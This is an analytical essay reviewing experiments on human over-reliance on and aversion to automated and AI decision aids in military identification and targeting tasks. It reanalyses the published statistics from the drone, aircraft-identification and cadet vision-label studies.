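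The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis of the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In the student experiment mentioned earlier, by contrast, participants who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Perhaps professional pilots already feel answerable for their flying, so an experimenter's demand adds little, and the same might be true of officers.

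The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence they would have expected but that had not been there. After a bad strike, an officer could likewise tell an investigator that she had checked the software's label, and sincerely believe it, when she had not.

### Telling friend from foe

Armies became interested in these questions because soldiers kept shooting their own side. One proposed remedy is a device on the rifle that sends a laser signal to the target, which a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. An answer identifies the target as a friend, but no answer could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

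In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) had 91 college students look at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and say whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone and others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The researchers reported a rate of 0.27 for misuse (over-reliance) and 0.13 for disuse (under-reliance). Misuse was more common at every level of reliability, even 60 per cent, which is not much better than chance.

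Research on cockpit alerts has produced similar results. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but not by enough. When an aid is less than roughly 75 per cent reliable, they may keep using it even though they would do better to ignore it. They depend too little on a very reliable aid, so they do better than they would alone but not as well as if they simply followed it.

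Accountability may help most when an automated aid is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat-identification task with 52 students. Those whose aid was 60 per cent reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80 per cent reliable, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

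### Why it helps to know how often an aid is wrong

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, working with Canada's defence research agency, tested whether people use a rifle-mounted device better if they know how reliable it is (summarised in Bryant, 2009, *Combat Identification (15au)*). Participants had trouble estimating the device's reliability themselves. Those who learned the true figure trusted and relied on the device more appropriately.

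An example with invented numbers shows why the figure matters. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and one friend in five has a broken transponder. The device stays silent for all 50 enemies and for 10 friends, so a silent target is an enemy 83 per cent of the time. If half the friends' transponders are broken, the device stays silent for 25 friends, and a silent target is an enemy only 67 per cent of the time. The soldier sees the same thing on his rifle in both cases. Without the failure rate he can't know how likely a silent target is to be an enemy, and he is unlikely to learn it from experience unless someone tells him afterwards whom he shot.

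The Canadian researchers measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell enemies from friends. Response bias is how much evidence he wants before he shoots. A soldier who becomes more trigger-happy will hit more enemies and also more friends, without being any better at telling them apart. The theory also gives the best threshold for shooting:

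best threshold = (friends / enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

The threshold is how many times more likely the visible evidence must be if the target is an enemy than if he is a friend before the soldier shoots. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 1 before the soldier uses the device. When the device stays silent, it should fall to 0.2 in the example with few broken transponders (10/50) and to 0.5 in the one with many (25/50). A soldier relies too much on the silence if his threshold drops further than this, and too little if it hardly moves.

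Belief, trust and reliance were only loosely linked. People who believed the device was accurate tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant takes this to mean that belief affects reliance through trust. This is plausible, but correlations alone can't establish it. In another experiment, changing how the device was switched on and how it displayed its answer affected people's trust but generally not their reliance. In a third, people were better at telling friend from foe when a symbol on the display faded as the device became less reliable.

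### Recommendations for assigning weapons

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a task closer to the commander's job. Their 18 participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One version of the software organised the relevant information and left the comparison to the participant. Three others recommended pairings, some more directively than others. The software was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

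Correct advice made decisions faster. When the software was right 80 per cent of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended pairings than if it only organised information. At 60 per cent this difference disappeared, presumably because participants had learned to check everything. Someone given organised information still has to compare the options and may notice that something is wrong, whereas someone given a recommendation can skip the comparison. This is the best early evidence that the difference between descriptive and prescriptive software matters for errors, although the sample was only 18 people. It also suggests that people are least prepared for mistakes by software that is usually right. This does not justify using worse software, because software that is right 60 per cent of the time makes twice as many mistakes as software that is right 80 per cent of the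 time.

### Forecasters who rejected the algorithm

Research on forecasting had meanwhile produced a seemingly opposite result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms to forecast, and those that did made fewer errors. Better-run firms may both forecast well and buy software, so the survey doesn't prove that the algorithms reduced the errors. The paper also cites experiments in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms' forecasts.

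*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined why people avoid using algorithms. Participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

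The participants had some reason to prefer a person to a fixed formula, since a person may learn from a bad forecast while the formula will repeat its mistake. But the person had the worse record and the participants' own money was at stake, so the choice was justified only if they expected the person to improve a great deal.

Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants did not know how the algorithm worked. The researchers measured the advice's influence using a metric called "weight of advice".

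### How both results can be true

One difference between these studies is whether participants saw the aid make mistakes. The participants who turned against algorithms in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had watched them make mistakes, and those who had seen no forecasts were more willing to use them. Skitka's students could discover the aid's mistakes only by checking the instruments, so a student who never checked would never learn that the aid had misled her. Military software is likely to make both obvious mistakes and mistakes that go unnoticed. Labelling a haystack "vehicle" is harmless and obvious, but it could greatly reduce trust in the software, as visible errors did among the Australian cadets who took part in the vision AI experiment. If the software labels a tripod "launcher", a man could be killed without anyone at the screen ever finding out that the label was wrong.

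Logg and colleagues also found that participants' preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. People may rate a computer's judgement above a stranger's and still rate their own above both. The result for people's own estimates is more relevant to an analyst watching a drone feed, who is usually comparing the software's label with what she can see herself. A commander choosing between a program's recommendation and a staff officer's is closer to the participants who chose between an algorithm and another person.

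In the same series of experiments, professionals who regularly made forecasts in their work on American national security relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. It is therefore risky to assume that officers will defer to a machine as much as students do, or that experts who resist its advice are showing good judgement.

Finally, people can rely on an algorithm more than on a person and still rely on it too little. Suppose the best weight on some advice is 0.7, and people give it 0.3 if they think it came from a person and 0.4 if they think it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm, but generally gave advice from either source less weight than it deserved. The cockpit experimenters could find over-reliance easily partly because they had supplied instruments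 that were never wrong, so any response that contradicted those instruments was a mistake.

### What has changed with current AI

Later research has confirmed that people follow wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that incorrect suggestions from a supposed AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita apply the concept of automation bias to current AI and warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system.

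Studies have also continued to find algorithm aversion. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite studies published up to 2023 in which people penalised algorithms more heavily than humans for errors. They also point out that people examine information more critically when they are accountable for their decisions. This scrutiny seemed to protect people from a bad aid in the combat-identification task, but it could also lead a manager or an officer to reject a good aid because of a few known errors.

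The advice about disclosing reliability is harder to apply now. In the older experiments, the researcher fixed the aid's reliability at a figure such as 80 per cent. A vision program may be accurate in a desert at noon but inaccurate in a wet street at dusk, so its average accuracy would mislead an analyst in either place. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback meant to correct people's trust did not make their use of automated advice more accurate, one of several disappointing results in recent trials of safeguards.

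Nearly all of this research measured factual accuracy, so it is relevant to the cameraman mistaken for a fighter but much less so to the commander who must decide whether two civilian deaths are too many. The Canadian formula accounts for that sort of question through how bad it is to shoot a friend compared with sparing an enemy. If someone considers the first mistake ten times as bad as the second, the thresholds in the example rise from 0.2 and 0.5 to 2 and 5, and he should hold fire in many cases where he would otherwise have shot. The experimenters decided in advance how bad each mistake was so that they could calculate a correct answer, and none of the aids offered advice on that judgement.

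## Experiments in which AI advice changed who was identified as an enemy

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people often changed their minds about who was an enemy because a robot's random advice contradicted their judgement. The results depend on some unusual features of the task, so they support the pessimistic view, that people will defer to a machine even when it is wrong, less strongly than they appear to.

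### The drone task

Participants controlled a simulated drone that visited 12 destinations. The researchers told them to kill the violent enemies who occupied some destinations and spare the civilian allies who occupied the others. At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed past, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde, which meant civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

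The robot then gave its opinion. It agreed with each participant six times and disagreed six times, in a fixed order, whatever the right answer was. Participants identified the target again, rated their confidence again, heard the robot's view once more, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never found out whether they had been right.

The first experiment used 135 students, most of them women, with an average age of 21. About half sat in a room with a life-sized humanoid robot that turned, gestured and changed its facial expression, and the rest saw the same robot projected on a screen. The second experiment used 423 Americans, with an average age of 42, who took part online. Each worked with one of three on-screen machines: the humanoid, a box with cameras that spoke the same lines, or the same box giving its identifications only as text.

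| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed identification after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Fired or withdrew against their first identification, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

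Having the robot physically in the room made no detectable difference, but making it look and behave more like a person made a small one. Online participants changed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with the talking box and 65.1 per cent with the box that only displayed text. The text-only result, almost as high as the others, matters most for decision support because text on a screen is much closer to what an analyst or commander would see than a robot with a face.

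Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results can't show that people deferred to the robot because it was a machine. A stranger who had seen the same photographs and disagreed half the time might have been just as persuasive.

### Changes in confidence

The robot affected people's confidence even when it didn't change their answers. Average confidence in the first identification was about 55 out of 100 in both experiments. It rose by 16 points when the robot agreed, although the robot was guessing and its agreement was no evidence that the participant was right. When the robot disagreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence fell by 9.5 points in the first experiment and 8.4 in the second.

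If the software agrees with a commander who has already decided to strike, he may become much surer without having better reason to be, and stop looking for evidence that he is wrong.

Participants tended to follow the robot when they were less sure of their own answer, which is not in itself a sign of bias. Students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The gap was almost the same among online participants.

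### How far accuracy fell

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reported that people's first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and that accuracy fell to about 50 per cent for their final choices. In the paper, the lower accuracy applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed, though readers of the release could easily take it to cover all final choices. The release also says that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper reports that people changed their minds in about two-thirds of disagreements. That figure doesn't show how many people changed their minds at least once, or how many always gave way.

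If people reverse their answers without regard to whether they are right, the result is easy to calculate. Let p be the accuracy of their first answers and r the reversal rate. After a disagreement,

accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

If initial accuracy (p) were 0.7 and participants reversed two-thirds of their judgements when the robot disagreed (r), accuracy after a disagreement would be about 43 per cent. It would stay at about 70 per cent when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all trials would be about 57 per cent. With the students' lower reversal rate, overall accuracy would be about 58 per cent.

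The students were right in 53.8 per cent of disagreements. Given their first-answer accuracy of 72.1 per cent, blind reversals would have left them right in 46 per cent. If their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the others, they must have given up about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They evidently still remembered something of the right symbol. Their final accuracy over all 12 trials comes to about 63 per cent, so the robot lowered their accuracy by about 9 percentage points overall, half the 18-point fall that Holbrook and colleagues report for disagreements.

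The figure for the online participants is harder to explain. If they had reversed their answers blindly, they would have ended up right in about 45 per cent of disagreements, but the paper reports 41.3 per cent. That would mean they gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, yet the paper's own analysis found the opposite. Both can be true only if first answers were right more than 75 per cent of the time in the trials where the robot went on to disagree, which is unlikely because the average was 65 per cent and the photographs came in random order. One of the published numbers may be wrong. If the 41.3 per cent is correct, the robot lowered these participants' accuracy over all trials by about 12 points, to about 53 per cent.

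### Was it overtrust?

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. Judged by results, they are right, because the robot was no more accurate than chance and the students would have scored 72 per cent by ignoring it. It is less clear that the students were unreasonable, because that depends on what they could have known.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. But it also said it could process images like those in the task. The physical robot turned towards the photographs as if watching them, and the researchers had programmed it to agree with each participant's answer in a practice trial. Nobody told participants that its opinions were random. Most people who hear that a machine is fallible will still suppose that it is right more often than not, since they would otherwise see little reason for the experimenters to supply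 it.

Switching was reasonable if the robot was likely to be more accurate than the students had been on the answers they gave up, which were probably their weaker ones. On the same assumptions as before, those answers had been right about 66 per cent of the time, and the answers they kept about 81 per cent. Switching would therefore have improved their accuracy, on average, if the robot had been right more than 66 per cent of the time and had made its mistakes independently of theirs. With a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time, the same readiness to switch would have raised their overall accuracy from 72 to about 86 per cent.

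It does not seem foolish to believe that a machine built for image processing could remember a tick or a tilde at least two-thirds of the time. In the second experiment, participants gave the robot's ability at the task an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred to it more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that participants changed their answers partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not simply to conform. That is plausible, but participants gave these ratings afterwards, and some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

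Holbrook and colleagues also suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but this was weak evidence. A perfect robot would disagree half the time with someone who was only guessing, and many participants felt they were nearly guessing. Even a participant who knew she was right 72 per cent of the time would have learned little. In 12 trials, she should expect about four disagreements with a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time and six with one that guesses. Six disagreements are only about 2.2 times as likely with the guessing robot. If she at first thought the good robot three times as likely as the guessing one, she should still have thought the good robot slightly more likely after six disagreements.

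Information about the AI's accuracy would have changed this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had been told, or had seen, were more accurate. Holbrook's participants had neither kind of information. Armed forces could provide it by testing software before fielding it and telling users the results.

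The participants also could not look at the symbol again, so the robot was contradicting their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. People seem especially ready to give way when a robot contradicts a memory. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants tended to trust a household healthcare robot over a person's memory, and most often explained the conflict by supposing that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. A commander who hears a short summary of drone footage and never sees it is more like Holbrook's participants than an analyst who can usually replay the video or ask a colleague to look. The disappearing symbol may also help explain why Holbrook's results differ so much from those in Australia, where AI labels on fairly simple scenes made no detectable difference.

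### From identifying an enemy to killing one

The robot advised participants on a factual question, which symbol a photograph had carried. The researchers had already settled the ethical question by telling participants to kill enemies and spare civilians. A participant who changed "civilian" to "enemy" and then fired was following the same rule with a different belief about the target. The experiments therefore show that unreliable advice can lead people to kill the wrong targets in a simulation, but not that it changes how many civilian deaths they would accept or what they think justifies killing.

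The results still show some signs of moral caution. In both experiments, the odds that participants would abandon a first identification of "enemy" were about 1.6 times the odds that they would abandon one of "civilian", judging by the published coefficients. The corresponding ratio for the decision to fire was 2.1 in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation, and that unreliable advice to harm might influence people less than unreliable advice to hold back.

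The larger ratio for firing is the better evidence for this, because a quirk of memory should have affected identification and firing about equally. It is also notable because the researchers had tried to make withdrawing no easier on the conscience than firing, by telling participants that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians. But participants may also have been more likely to say "enemy" when they were unsure, and so less committed to that answer from the start.

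After a disagreement, students went against their first identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when they identified the target again, but in 61.9 per cent when they decided whether to fire. At least a few must therefore have kept their identification and then acted against it. The paper does not report whether these students mostly withdrew while still thinking they saw an enemy, which would be a sensible response to doubt, or mostly fired at what they still believed were civilians.

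### Civilians playing a game

Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as seriously as possible. They did this because students and online volunteers playing a game might otherwise have no reason to care whom they killed. Participants said in interviews and questionnaires that they had taken the simulation seriously.

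The questionnaire is weaker evidence that participants took the task seriously in the online experiment, because the researchers kept only people who said they had. The reluctance to fire is more convincing, since participants would all have had to happen to fake the same behavior. Most of them were probably trying.

But people who try hard can still be swayed by advice. A conscientious person who believes the robot has a better memory than hers should follow its advice, because lives depend on the right answer. The evidence that participants took the task seriously therefore counters the claim that they were careless, but it doesn't show whether their trust in the robot was reasonable.

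The study also does not show that trained officers would act the same way. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they recommend experiments with soldiers, police officers and medical staff. They speculate that stress could make people trust a machine more, or could make an experienced operator fall back on her training. The UC Merced press release suggests that the findings could also apply, to some degree, to buying a home, although a buyer can go back and look at the house again.

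No direct replication of the drone experiments appears to have been published. UC Merced's *How I AI* describes related work in Holbrook's laboratory on whether people would obey a humanoid robot during a fire or a mass shooting, but this work does not retest the original result.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) reports a much larger experiment that compared advice from AI with advice from a person. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. The samples were nationally representative in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and representative of urban adults in China and Russia.

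Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After practising five times with feedback, they had ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each, in which something hid part of the aircraft. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing.

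People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, whereas the reversal rates in the drone experiments cover only disagreements. An adviser that is right at random disagrees half the time, so if people changed their answers only after disagreements, the comparable reversal rate would be about 46 per cent. Measured over all trials, the rates in the drone experiments would be about 30 and 35 per cent, so advice was less influential with the aircraft.

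Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, which is hardly better than guessing, so most had good reason to welcome help. Those who did better in practice relied on the AI less. People with no correct practice answers later changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect scores. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3 or 4 percentage points. Both results fit the idea that people follow advice more when they are less sure of their own judgement, although the effect of difficulty was small.

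Whether the adviser was human or AI mattered less than one might expect. People followed the human more when the advisers were described as extensively tested, and the AI more when they were described as still in testing. Describing an adviser as well tested raised the rate of switching by less than 2 percentage points for both the human and the AI.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in people's background in AI, which they measured with an index that combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would trust it too much, and those who knew a lot would trust it about the right amount. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

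The rate of switching did rise and fall in roughly this way. The statistical model's estimates were 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. For familiarity alone, the estimates were 19, 29 and 22 per cent, in the same order.

A lower rate of switching doesn't necessarily show better judgement. The advice was right half the time, so someone who changed her answer was roughly as likely to correct a mistake as to make one. Labelling the middle group as biased and the top group as well calibrated requires evidence about which advice they followed. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence of this kind. Among people who had done badly when practising, those with more background in AI decided more accurately whether to accept the AI's correction, with accuracy rising from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. That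 supports their theory better than the curve does. But few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 out of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimates for real experts are uncertain.

### The same task with West Point cadets

In May 2025 researchers gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, sex and background in AI.

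This is good evidence that a result from the general public may overstate how easily a wrong label would sway a future officer. Kahn and colleagues admit that it does not show that military training made the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability or effort. The task also could not reveal errors of omission, because the AI gave advice every time participants had a chance to reconsider.

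Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice. The figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 rounds, close to the researchers' total of 516. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

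The share of needed corrections that each group accepted can be roughly estimated. If half the advice was right, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds and changed their answers in 29 of them. If their first answers were as accurate as during practice, only about 59 of those 258 were wrong, so the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they were offered. The same calculation gives about a fifth for the civilians. Both groups were probably less accurate under time pressure than during practice, which would lower both fractions, but the cadets may well have been better than the civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

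Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advice. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though advisers described as tested and untested were equally likely to be wrong.

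## The Australian experiment in which AI labels made no detectable difference

In August and September 2024, 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched short films of a stranger approaching their comrades and decided whether to shoot. Some of the films had labels like those a vision AI system would add, and some of those labels were wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the cadets decided correctly with correct labels, incorrect labels or no labels. The experiment is the main evidence that soldiers might disregard AI advice. But the published figures imply that the cadets shot many unarmed people, and that correct labels did little to prevent this.

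### The gunner's task

A pilot study in 2023 had suggested that labels have some influence on moral decisions. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023), a poster about the pilot, reports that vision AI sometimes fails if soldiers paint their weapons unusual colours. The pilot's design left room for other explanations of the labels' apparent influence, so the researchers recommended a more tightly controlled experiment, which they ran the following year.

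Each cadet played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint. The gunner had to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission on foot. The briefing described the area as hostile and warned that civilians there carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not mark someone as an enemy. Cadets could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They also saw the Red Card, a pocket-sized list of the Australian Army's conditions for opening fire.

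The films lasted about 20 seconds each and came in two series. In the first, someone in military or civilian clothing comes out of a cabin, approaches a member of the reconnaissance party and produces either a rifle or a camera. In the second, a man or a woman walks past a member of the party and produces a gun or a phone. Each scene had three versions, with a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, making 12 versions in each series. Every cadet saw six clips from each series in random order. They moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to fire, which ended the clip.

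The researchers wrote the labels themselves, without using an AI system, to imitate a commercial product called Athena AI. This let them control exactly when a label was wrong. They counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot someone with a rifle or a gun, or held fire when the person had a camera or a phone. Dobos and colleagues give the example of a person who approaches with a rifle and aims at friendly troops, so the armed figures showed their intentions as well as their weapons.

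Dobos and colleagues reasonably call the correct decision the ethically correct one, because the law and the rules of engagement required it. But the researchers had already settled the rule, so the cadets' task was mostly factual. They had to work out what the person was holding and what he was about to do with it. Like the drone experiments with the random robot, this experiment therefore tested whether advice changes who gets shot, not whether it changes anyone's view of when shooting is justified.

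The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the initial results showed no effect of the labels, the researchers suspected that the weapons and actions were so easy to see that no one needed a label. A month later, they showed darkened, blurred versions of the same films to 27 other cadets. In the second group, 44 per cent were second-year students, compared with none in the first, and a third had experience of similar scenarios, compared with 11 per cent. Fewer had taken the academy's course in military ethics. Any differences between the two rounds' results may therefore be partly due to differences between the cadets.

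Cadets decided correctly 77.6 per cent of the time with clear footage and 69.4 per cent with blurred footage. Nearly all the difficulty was in the clips with a rifle or a camera, where the error rate was 38.9 per cent with clear footage and 51.0 per cent with blurred footage. If each series supplied half the clips, accuracy on the clips with a gun or a phone must have been about 94 per cent with clear footage and 90 per cent with blurred footage.

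### What the model found about labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two values, in this case right and wrong. The method works with odds. A cadet who is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The model takes the natural logarithm of the odds and treats it as a sum:

log-odds of a correct decision = intercept + effect of the object + effect of clothing or gender + effect of the label

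A positive effect makes a correct decision more likely, and a negative effect makes it less likely. Each label effect is the difference from the average of the three label conditions, so the three effects add up to zero. The researchers published the effects of correct labels and of no label, with standard errors. The effect of incorrect labels can be calculated by subtracting those two effects from zero.

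| Clips | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.14 |
| Rifle or camera, blurred | 0.14 (0.30) | −0.55 (0.31) | 0.41 |
| Gun or phone, clear | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.15 (0.34) | −0.29 |
| Gun or phone, blurred | −0.27 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.43) | −0.02 |

If cadets had followed the labels, they should have made better decisions with correct labels than with incorrect ones in every row. They did so in the two rows for clear footage, but did worse with correct labels in the two rows for blurred footage. None of the published label effects was statistically significant. By comparison, cadets did far worse when the person held a camera rather than a rifle, an effect of about −1.7 in both rounds of rifle-and-camera clips, with a standard error of about 0.2.

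"Not significant" does not mean "no effect". It means that the data are compatible with an effect of zero, and they may be compatible with a good deal else. Take the 0.00 for correct labels in the first row. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.00 ± 1.96 × 0.21 = −0.41 to 0.41

Correct labels could have multiplied the odds of a right decision by anything from 0.66 to 1.51, compared with the average label condition. Cadets were right on 61 per cent of these clips, and applying the interval to that figure gives a range of about 51 to 70 per cent. A commander would care a great deal about an effect at either end of that range.

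Combining all the clips gives a more precise estimate. In clear footage, cadets were right 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 75.9 per cent with incorrect labels and 78.2 per cent with none. In blurred footage, the figures were 69.4, 72.2 and 66.7 per cent. These figures almost certainly cover all the clips, because their averages match the accuracy over both series. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present them as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but that can't be right, because cadets were correct on only 61 and 49 per cent of those clips.

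On that reading, and with a third of the clips in each label condition, cadets in the two rounds combined were right 75.6 per cent of the time with correct labels and 74.7 per cent with incorrect ones. The difference is less than one percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way if each decision is treated as independent. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the labels' accuracy, at least under these conditions, but not an effect of five points, which could mean many deaths in a long campaign.

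The largest label effect in the table is the −0.55 for blurred rifle-and-camera clips with no label. It is 1.77 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The researchers marked a clothing effect as significant at only 1.80 standard errors from zero, so they seem to have used a looser test there, which this label effect would also pass. It is still weak evidence that labels mattered, because with eight label effects in the table, chance alone would produce at least one this large almost half the time. In those clips, decisions were also slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, so cadets were not benefiting from the information in the labels.

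The model also does not separately measure whether labels made cadets more willing to fire, because it predicts only whether each decision was correct. If any label, right or wrong, made cadets more willing to fire, they would shoot more armed figures and more unarmed ones, and their overall accuracy might hardly change. Detecting this would require estimating the effect of the labels separately for armed and unarmed figures.

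### A mistake in converting the results to probabilities

The researchers also converted the model's results into probabilities, which are easier to understand, but the probabilities for labels appear to be wrong. The error is small and does not affect the significance tests, but it reverses the direction of two results.

The model uses two codes for each label condition. An incorrect label is −1 and −1, a correct label is 1 and 0, and no label is 0 and 1. Going from an incorrect label to a correct one should therefore change both codes, but the published probabilities match a calculation that changes only the first. This gives 1 and −1, a combination that does not describe any of the clips.

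Take a figure in military clothing with a rifle, in blurred footage. With an incorrect label, the log-odds are

−0.14 + 1.67 − 0.02 + 0.41 = 1.92

which is a probability of about 87 per cent, as published. For a correct label, the last term should be 0.14, which gives 1.65 and a probability of 83.9 per cent. The published figure is 89.97 per cent. Someone reading the published table would conclude that correcting the label helped cadets a little, when according to the researchers' own model it went with slightly worse decisions. The same correction changes the probability with no label from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent.

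The other reversal is in the clear clips with a gun or a phone. In the published table, the chance of a correct decision falls from 91.85 per cent with an incorrect label to 89.37 per cent with no label. According to the model's estimates, it rises slightly, to about 93 per cent.

### Who was shot

The probabilities for different objects don't have this problem, and they are much more alarming. The model's starting case is a figure in military clothing with a rifle and an incorrect label. In clear footage, the model predicts that cadets would decide correctly 94 per cent of the time. That falls to 32 per cent if the figure holds a camera instead, and to 20 per cent if the footage is also blurred. The only incorrect decision about someone with a camera is to shoot, so the model implies that cadets shot such a person about two-thirds of the time in clear footage and four-fifths of the time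 in blurred footage.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when the correct action was to hold fire, but only 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. They infer that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. In blurred footage, the figures were 86.0 and 62.8 per cent.

The researchers' interpretation of these figures can't be right. Half of the versions in each series called for fire. If cadets had been right on 96.1 per cent of the unarmed half and 68.9 per cent of the armed half, their overall accuracy would have been 82.5 per cent, but it was 77.6. For it to be 77.6, about 68 per cent of the clips would have had to show an armed person.

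The figures make sense if they describe accuracy given the cadet's choice. When cadets held fire they were right 96.1 per cent of the time, and when they fired they were right 68.9 per cent of the time. The caption to the researchers' chart supports this, since it describes the results as divided by "participant decision". If f is the share of clips in which cadets fired, then

0.689f + 0.961(1 − f) = 0.776

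and f is about 0.68. The same calculation for blurred footage gives about 0.72. Cadets therefore fired in more than two-thirds of the clips, although only about half of the clips called for it.

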